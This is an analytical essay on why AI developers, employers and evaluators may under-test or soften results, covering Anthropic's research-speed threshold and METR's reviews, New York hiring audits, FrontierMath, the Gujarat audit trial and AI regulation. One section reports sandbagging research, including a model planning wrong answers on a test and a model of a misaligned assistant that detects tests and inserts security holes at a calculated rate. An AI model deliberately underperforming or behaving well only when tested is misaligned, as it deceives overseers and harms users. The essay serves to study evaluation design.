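Secret questions and sealed chips guard against developers who want a high score, but sometimes a company wants a low one. If a model does well on a test of dangerous abilities, its developer may have to add safeguards or delay the release, and the result can help put the model in the EU's "systemic risk" class. An employer that audits its hiring software may produce evidence that rejected applicants can use in court.

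Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its new model could help someone attack computer networks. If the developer finds that ability, its own safety policy requires safeguards and a delay that together cost $50 million. A thorough test costs $1 million. Testing therefore costs the developer $16 million on average, while not testing costs nothing until somebody misuses the model. A developer that expects to pay for the damage still has a reason to test, but much of the damage would fall on other people.

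### How a test can miss an ability

| What goes wrong | Example | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Under-elicitation (too little effort or too few tools) | The model gets one attempt at each task | Limited time and computing power |
| Narrow choice of tests | The test covers chemistry facts but not planning an experiment | Nobody has written a good test of planning |
| Late testing | Staff use the model for months before anyone tests it | Good tests take time to prepare |
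| Favourable reading | The developer treats a result just below a threshold as safely below it | The evidence points both ways |
| Underperformance by the model | The model gives wrong answers when it recognises the test | Training produced the behaviour by accident |

A developer can under-elicit a model without trickery. In an earlier example, allowing five attempts at each task instead of one raised a model's score from 30 to 83 per cent. If safeguards are required at 50 per cent, the developer would have to add them after testing with five attempts but not with one. It would prefer to report 83 per cent when advertising the model and 30 per cent when trying to avoid the safeguards. The higher score is the better guide to what a criminal could do with the model if they can try five times and see which attempt worked.

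A success shows that a model has an ability, while a failure shows only that it didn't succeed under those conditions. In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 very hard software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tried had solved, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic.

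### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The second is that the speed-up is plausibly due to AI doing the research, not to more computing power or other resources.

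Anthropic had already had trouble measuring this. Its February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Models had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Even if all 16 had said that the model couldn't do the work, as many as one in six of a much larger staff might have disagreed.

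METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that the report had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. A weak test can give the right answer, which makes it harder to tell whether the company chose the test because it was weak.

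According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic had given METR access to internal material, including a private version of the report. In that version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

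METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, the August report probably understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Even an understatement wouldn't prove intent, because the measurements leave a lot of room for honest disagreement. Most of METR's team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but Brinsa reports that 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. A benchmark-based estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on one assumption about task difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration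 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also gave METR the higher estimate, which a company trying to hide it would be unlikely to do.

Still, an estimate this uncertain lets a company choose the more convenient reading without stating anything false. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects laboratories to change or sidestep a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. Staff who see no danger in a model will look for reasons the rule doesn't apply to it, even when they are acting in good faith.

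Anthropic first told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then stated in an amended prospectus on 10 November that it had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the amendment, in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model didn't meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its assessment, thought the threshold had already been crossed.

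A company has different incentives when it writes a prospectus than when it writes a safety report. Investors can sue if the company leaves out an important risk, and some may welcome news that its research is speeding up. These incentives may have affected the wording, but METR had published its findings five days before the amended prospectus, so the timing alone doesn't show why Anthropic changed its position.

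### Models that underperform on purpose

Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models, when instructed to, can answer questions about dangerous subjects wrongly and still do well on general knowledge. The team also trained models to do poorly on the dangerous subjects unless the user typed a password. Researchers call this kind of strategic underperformance sandbagging.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on deceptive models, points out that the models in this research were told to underperform. It also describes an experiment with a less direct instruction, in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half of the test questions right. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

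Results like the first are weak evidence about what models do when nobody prompts them. They do show that this kind of cheating is possible, because a developer who wanted to fool a regulator could write such a prompt. There is no public evidence that an AI developer has submitted a model built to fail. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

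Models also sometimes consider underperforming when the test material gives them a reason. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces reasoning that Claude 3.7 wrote during a biology test. According to the documents the model had been given, a high score would prevent its deployment. It planned some wrong answers, then reasoned that this might be a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones.

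Later work on detection has had mixed results. Evaluators who see only a model's answers often can't tell whether it is underperforming deliberately or lacks the ability. If they are allowed to train the model, a little extra training on correct answers often restores a hidden ability. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI model to review GPT-5's written reasoning and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading. This evidence is useful, but the checklist depends on the developer's honesty, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer.

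### Testing a model that may recognise the test

Kovařík and colleagues argue that tests should allow for models that understand their situation and adapt to it. They stress that this applies even if a model only behaves as if it were reasoning strategically. In one experiment they cite, researchers tried to prevent simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce quickly by checking their rate of reproduction in particular test periods. The organisms couldn't reason, but they evolved to reproduce slowly during the test periods and quickly the rest of the time.

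The main example is a coding assistant. The company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it would insert security holes into customers' code if it could get away with it. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it finds no holes, and then uses it for 10,000 jobs.

| What a misaligned assistant does | Chance that it passes | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
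|---|---|---|
| Inserts a hole in 1% of all jobs, tested or not | 0.004% | Less than 1 in 20,000 |
| Recognises every test and behaves well in it | 100% | 50%, as before |
| Can't tell tests from real jobs, and picks the best rate for its aims | 37% | 27% |

The first row is the usual argument for testing, and it assumes that the assistant's behaviour is fixed. In the third row, the assistant gains one unit from every hole it inserts after release and nothing from honest work. If it inserts holes at rate *p*, its average gain is

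(1 − *p*)^1,000 · 10,000*p*

which is highest when *p* is 1/1,001. The assistant then inserts about ten holes if the company releases it. With 10,000 tests, the best rate would fall to about 1 in 10,000 and the expected number of holes to one, but the assistant would still pass 37 per cent of the time. More testing in this model therefore limits the damage without making the company more likely to catch the assistant.

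The result changes again if the assistant sometimes sees proof of whether it is in a test or in real use. If it can expect unmistakable signs of real use later, such as a live customer database, its best plan may be to behave well until they appear. No number of tests without such signs would then catch it. If the proof comes mainly as signs of testing, their absence suggests real use, so the assistant may misbehave in tests that lack them and be caught. Evaluators therefore have to remove signs of testing and also reproduce the features that would convince the assistant it was in real use.

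Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking these numbers as facts about real models. A real assistant might also cause harm that graders miss or mistake for an honest error. Some researchers expect evaluators to keep making tests that models can't recognise, while others think testing will eventually fail for very capable models and give false reassurance. Kovařík and colleagues consider neither view proven, and want tests designed to withstand strategic behaviour unless there is compelling evidence that a model isn't capable of it. They are probably right to worry, since Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut far less often when told that it was in a benchmark.

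### New York's hiring audits

Companies that deploy AI can avoid bad results more simply by not testing or not publishing. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain hiring software to have it independently audited each year for racial and gender bias, post the results, and tell applicants that they use the software.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, and only 11 had posted both. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

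The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. It applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers who answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, is exempt or uses no such software.

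The audits that employers did post showed few signs of discrimination. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the software selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in US employment law. Only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8, later took it down, and didn't reply when the researchers asked about it.

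Employers can also narrow the audit. The city's rules let employers omit any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and they left out a fifth of the ratios for this reason. Small samples give unreliable ratios, but most of the omissions concerned Indigenous groups, so the audits reveal very little about them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit may also exclude certain periods of past data if the employer discloses the choice.

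An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason to keep it private. The result doesn't break the city's law, which sets no minimum ratio, but publishing it may invite a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year. If publishing carried even a 5 per cent chance of a $20 million lawsuit, the expected cost would be $1 million. The fine was also unlikely, because the city relied on complaints to enforce the law.

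The state comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had received two complaints in two years. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services firm, reports that the city examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The comptroller's press release, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing.

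### When is silence bad news?

In some markets, buyers can safely assume the worst about a company that publishes nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in 1981. Suppose the lowest impact ratios in five employers' audits are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60. Everyone knows that the audits exist, nobody can fake one, and publishing is free. If all five stay silent, applicants assume the average, 0.81, so the best three gain by publishing. Applicants then assume an average of 0.675 for the remaining two, so the employer with 0.75 publishes too. Only the worst employer stays silent, and applicants can infer that its ratio is 0.60.

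This reasoning fails quickly once publishing has a downside. If legal risk is as bad for an employer as losing 0.10 from its ratio, the employer with 0.75 does better by staying silent, and applicants can't tell it from the one with 0.60. If the risk is as bad as losing 0.15, even the best employer would get only 0.80 from publishing first, compared with 0.81 from staying silent, so no employer will be the first to publish.

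Outsiders also can't infer a bad result from silence if they don't know who has a result to hide. Suppose 80 of 100 employers use no hiring software, ten have good audits and publish them, and ten have bad audits and don't. Only one in nine of the silent employers is hiding a bad audit. The same applies to AI developers. If a developer has always reported a certain test and leaves it out of its latest announcement, readers have some reason to suspect a poor score. They can infer very little when it leaves out one of the hundreds of benchmarks that few developers report.

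### Weak tests behind strong claims

A company can also gain from a weak test that leaves a flattering claim unchallenged. Workado, an American company, advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the detector, though sold for all kinds of writing, had been built for academic writing and was right only 53 per cent of the time on general text. Workado agreed to an order that bars it from making such claims without reliable evidence.

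*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a tool from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but the study found 0.63 across about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. The study covered only one hospital system, and such a gap can arise without deception because a tool may work worse on new patients. But hundreds of hospitals were already using the tool, and a buyer who had seen only Epic's figures couldn't have known about the gap.

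### Making it costly not to look

Requiring companies to report results keeps them from staying silent only if regulators know which companies must report. New York could require every large employer to file a statement, even those that believe they are exempt, and publish all the statements in one place. An employer would then have to file a false statement to hide a bad audit, whereas today it can say nothing. But mandatory reporting on its own can discourage testing. In the example of the $50 million safeguards, the developer avoids reporting a result by not running the test.

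Rules on minimum effort close that gap. They could set the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and the latest date for testing. The date matters because, as Brinsa points out, a company may use a model internally well before the public hears about it. For staff surveys, METR recommended larger samples, more finely graded answers and different wording. However, companies may do only what a fixed minimum requires, and METR's trouble with Mythos 5 shows how soon hard tasks can become too easy to give an upper limit.

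Outsiders who repeat an evaluation can catch a convenient choice of tests or a generous reading of the results, as happened with Epic's tool and New York's 32 companies. Repeating an evaluation costs extra money and requires access, which companies may refuse or restrict. Outsiders can also fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, particularly if they have only a few days with it.

The effect of a penalty for skipping a test depends on how often outsiders check. Suppose outsiders re-test some of the models whose developers skipped the $1 million test, and always find the ability if it's there. A developer they catch must pay for the $50 million safeguards anyway, plus a penalty.

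| Share of untested models that outsiders check | Penalty needed to make testing the cheaper choice |
|---|---|
| 10% | $483 million |
| 25% | $163 million |
| 50% | $57 million |
| 100% | $3.3 million |

When checks are rare, penalties must be very large to deter developers, and a court or regulator may hesitate to impose them. Spending money on outside testing therefore probably achieves more than raising the maximum fine. The penalty should depend on whether the developer did the required testing, not on whether it reached the right conclusion. Otherwise a developer that tested carefully but made an honest mistake would face the same penalty as one that never tested.

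Another option is to reduce the legal risk of finding problems. Wright and colleagues note that no federal rule protects employers from liability based on an audit they publish under a city law. Such protection would make employers more willing to run audits and publish them, but it could deprive rejected applicants of their best evidence. A narrower rule could give an employer a set time to fix a problem and protect it only during that time.

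## Who pays the evaluator, and does independence change the findings?

Outsiders who repeat a company's tests can catch results that wrongly favor the company, provided they can report them without risking their income or access. The best evidence comes from an experiment with factories in India. When the factories no longer chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors reported far fewer false passes, and pollution fell. There is no comparable experiment on AI evaluators, many of whom depend on the developers they test, sometimes for money and often for access.

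### How an evaluator comes to depend on a developer

| Tie | Example |
|---|---|
| Fees | Arena sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks |
| Funding for a test | OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create a mathematics benchmark |
| Access | METR can study Anthropic's internal data only while Anthropic allows it |
| Review before publication | Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 |
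| Staff movement | Scale AI's chief executive left to run AI work at Meta |
| Other business | Scale AI sells training data and also runs leaderboards |

These ties give evaluators a financial reason to soften critical findings, though they don't show that anyone changed a result. Suppose an evaluator earns a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects the work to last five years. If a critical report makes losing that client 30 percentage points more likely, its expected cost to the evaluator is $1.5 million. Softening the report costs the evaluator money only if the truth comes out. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure and $10 million of other business at risk, that expected cost is $0.5 million, so the evaluator would be $1 million better off on average by softening the report.

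One way to encourage honest reports is to raise the chance of exposure to 20 per cent, which makes softening a report cost the evaluator $2 million. Another is to stop the developer from choosing its evaluator, so that a critical report no longer loses the evaluator a client. The second is more dependable because keeping a very large client can be worth the risk of exposure.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, whereas earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. According to Branford and Kraft, the public didn't know at the time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, that the two organisations had agreed to keep the funding secret until o3 came out, or that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

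In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that the contract with OpenAI had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it. He called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI was holding back to check results.

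Branford and Kraft go too far in concluding that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", since there is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a verbal promise gives outsiders almost no assurance, because they can't read it or check whether OpenAI kept it. It also leaves room for uses other than training, such as scoring several versions of a model on the problems and releasing the best.

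Epoch AI has since disclosed OpenAI's funding and access alongside the benchmark. In April 2025 it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10 per cent. OpenAI's 25 per cent came from a run with much more computing power, and Epoch AI was using an updated set of problems, so the gap doesn't prove cheating either. But customers learned what to expect from the released model only because someone other than its developer tested it.

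Besiroglu left that month with two colleagues to start Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. People who can write hard tests can also write hard training tasks, so the best evaluators can expect well-paid offers from the companies they evaluate.

### Data vendors as referees

Scale AI's position is more awkward than Epoch AI's was. It sells data to developers and also ranks their models on private questions in its SEAL leaderboards. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Truong and colleagues warn about companies that run private tests and also sell to developers, as Scale AI does. They don't report a case where Scale AI favoured a client, and the thorough repair of SWE-Bench Pro counts in its favour.

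Truong and colleagues contrast this with NIST's face recognition test. In 2006, for example, NIST tested every vendor on the same hidden data in the same environment. Governments and the biometrics industry trust NIST's rankings in large part because it has no products competing in that market.

Esposito and Zhang argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that companies have more reason to influence a benchmark as the stakes rise. In their model, a test item's weight is

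*ω* = *ω*₀ + *λℓa*

where *ω*₀ is the weight it would have had anyway, *ℓ* is the effort a company puts into influencing the designers, *λ* is how easily they give way, and *a* records whether the item favours that company. The company weighs the reward for a higher score against the cost of the effort. More influence pays when each extra point is worth more or when *λ* is larger.

Suppose developer A scores 80 on coding and 60 on law, while B scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, both get 70 overall. If A persuades the designers to give coding 60 per cent of the weight, A gets 72 and B gets 68. If each point is worth $1 million to A, the two extra points are worth $2 million. If a law later makes each point worth $5 million, they are worth $10 million, and $3 million of lobbying becomes worthwhile.

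This argument is theoretical, and its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption that influence works. Esposito and Zhang call favourable design the "normal condition" in markets where producers control the test, but they don't measure it. They think producers usually achieve it by choosing what to include and when to retire a benchmark, and the motives for those choices are hard to prove. For example, withdrawing support for SWE-Bench Pro suited OpenAI, but the benchmark also had serious flaws.

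They do observe pay. Micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, gave them data on more than 1,000 professionals, who earned on average 15 to 25 per cent more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for those doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest. This is evidence that good evaluators are expensive, which micro1 has an interest in people believing, but it doesn't show that anyone has captured a benchmark.

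### The Gujarat trial

The strongest causal evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

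The rules looked strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for a false report. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A plant that filed no report risked being closed and having its water and electricity cut off.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that disclosed their payments reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, whereas a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

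The researchers worked with the regulator to test a new system for two years at a randomly chosen half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated fee | A common pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
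| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 52,500 for the most accurate half |

With the accuracy payments, the average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees. The colleges usually returned within a couple of weeks, measured the same pollutants at the same places, and had no prospect of auditing these plants themselves.

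Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported a reading below the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a much lower one might have drawn attention. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80 per cent. They also reported pollution levels 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher.

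A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants on the new system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, auditing some plants that had chosen them and some that hadn't. Perhaps the most useful result is that these firms reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't chosen them. The improvement therefore can't be explained by honest firms replacing dishonest ones, and a firm's reputation is a poorer guide to its reports than who hired it.

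The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant on the new system got all of them. More money alone probably wouldn't have been enough. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the new fee was only 21,000 higher than the old average. An auditor who didn't expect to be checked could have kept the money and made up the numbers. Some evidence, though not from random assignment, suggests that the accuracy payments brought a further improvement in the second year.

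Duflo and colleagues also explain why each measure depends on the others. Repeat checks are less effective if lenient auditors still win more clients. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. Without checks, an auditor who receives a higher fee could still take a bribe. They caution that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

### Credit ratings

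Investors use credit ratings to judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating, so the arrangement is much like the old one in Gujarat.

Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the team that dealt with new business, and the size of the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the borrower and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study assigned payment at random, but if the two agencies only used different methods, their ratings wouldn't obviously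 differ more when more money was involved.

Borrowers can also distort ratings without corrupting any agency, by asking several for a rating and publishing only the highest. In 2008, New York's attorney general addressed part of this problem with an agreement that agencies would be paid up front. An agency then earns something even if the borrower dislikes its rating and goes elsewhere, but an up-front fee alone doesn't make the borrower publish the rating.

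More basic reform has proved difficult. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US Congress set up a board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the securities regulator also argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but that didn't become law. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

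### Unpaid, but dependent on access

METR avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from Anthropic for the reviews described here. It openly criticised the company's February and August risk reports, so an evaluator can evidently criticise a company it depends on for access. It is harder to know what METR would have written without that dependence.

METR is unusually open about the problem. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human knowledge or permission. The report states that METR's need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not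 to invite comparisons between the companies, but it still stands by its conclusions.

The companies' control over the text varied a good deal during the year.

| METR's review | What it could examine | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Risks at four companies, February to March | The most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information about their use | Leave without any public notice, or remove private information, but not veto the report |
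| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten working days with the model | Review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Anthropic's research speed, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Remove any private information, though METR could disclose that it had |

The right to leave quietly is a significant concession. Readers of the spring report know that four companies stayed, but can't tell whether a fifth saw its draft findings and withdrew. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the remaining ones give too favorable a picture, even if METR describes them honestly. The power to edit the September review also matters because the evidence came mainly from Anthropic, as METR (2026) acknowledges, though METR added a small number of its own tests.

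### The redactions of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed had the deepest access of the three. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from August to late October. METR saw internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also gave METR free tokens for running its models, and METR used most of them to analyse the data.

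Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This is believable, because records of how a leading laboratory trains its models would be valuable to rivals. But the same right to redact would let a company remove evidence because it was embarrassing, and readers could not tell from the published report which reason applied.

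The published evidence relied heavily on benchmark scores. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. A careful outsider with only the published evidence could settle on either number, and has to take METR's word that the hidden evidence supports a figure near two.

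Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow its progress, so readers learn that METR saw no clear bottleneck but not where it looked. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having even with them. He backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence.

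METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than removing material silently, but outsiders still can't check the reasoning.

Anthropic expanded the arrangement in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) promises METR "employee-like access" and also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. That comes fairly close to operational dependence, though it is hard to see how else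 anyone could study a company's internal systems.

Accenture has other business with Anthropic, the company it is supposed to evaluate. In December 2025 it announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help its clients adopt Claude. Whether this matters depends on how large that business is and how well Accenture separates its evaluation team from its partnership team, and the credit rating studies are a reason to ask about both.

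### How far the Gujarat lessons carry over

The general lesson from pollution probably applies to AI evaluation too, because it concerns incentives, although the specific remedies are harder to copy. An evaluator that a developer can drop has a reason to be lenient.

Random assignment needs a pool of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier AI developer, and some of them sell to a developer or employ its former staff. Excluding those with conflicts of interest might leave only two to choose from.

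Repeat checks need an agreed way to measure. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, or rerun a coding benchmark, and a large difference from the first result would be meaningful. Repeating a judgement about whether a model might escape human control is harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature here, because there are no settled methods and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could check. METR's estimate in November was so uncertain that a second honest team could easily have reported a different number.

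Accuracy bonuses have the same weakness. In Gujarat, the colleges' readings were treated as the right answers. If nobody knows the right answer, paying two evaluators to agree fails for the same reasons it fails with crowd workers. Bonuses would make sense for reruns of fixed tests and for forecasts that can be checked against later events, but not for most judgements of risk.

The largest difference between the Gujarat audits and METR's reviews is access. The Gujarat plants were legally required to file an audit and could lose their electricity if they didn't. A developer that dislikes METR's work can usually decline the next review. METR takes no fee, but it still has to be invited back, and it also relies on developers for model access and tokens in its wider research.

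The plants cleaned up because honest reports had consequences. If no regulator acts on an AI evaluation, better incentives for the evaluator might only make the report more accurate.

### Conditions that evaluators set themselves

According to Dave and colleagues, a group of third-party evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum proposed common minimum conditions in 2025. These cover access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside from a case.

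Shared terms among a group of evaluators could help each one resist pressure, because a developer can't get a better deal from another member. But they don't change who chooses the evaluator, and a developer can still hire one outside the group. A private group also can't fine a member for a false report or force a developer to open its systems, and its strongest sanction is to tell the public.

### What governments require

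Taxpayers fund the American and British institutes, CAISI and AISI, so they avoid commercial fees. Their staff choose their own methods, but neither institute has a general legal power to make a developer submit a model. They depend mostly on voluntary agreements, so an unhappy developer can reduce their access. They can test public or open-weight models without the developer's permission, which is one reason outsiders know more about those models than about the ones companies keep for internal use. American policy required some reporting from developers, but Dave and colleagues note that this ended in 2025.

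Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. The developer chooses the evaluator and would normally pay. The code calls for giving evaluators adequate access and lets them control the publication of their findings, within the limits of confidentiality.

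Signing is voluntary, but the underlying EU AI Act is binding. The European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it directly or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. These powers are the closest AI equivalent to the engineering colleges' surprise visits, if the Commission uses them often enough for developers to expect an evaluation.

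California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a model's risks, but the law does not require them to use any. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

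SB 53 also sensibly requires developers that redact a mandatory document to describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full version for five years so that investigators can compare the two. The rule covers developers' own documents, so it wouldn't necessarily have applied to METR's report.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but not to hire an outside evaluator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

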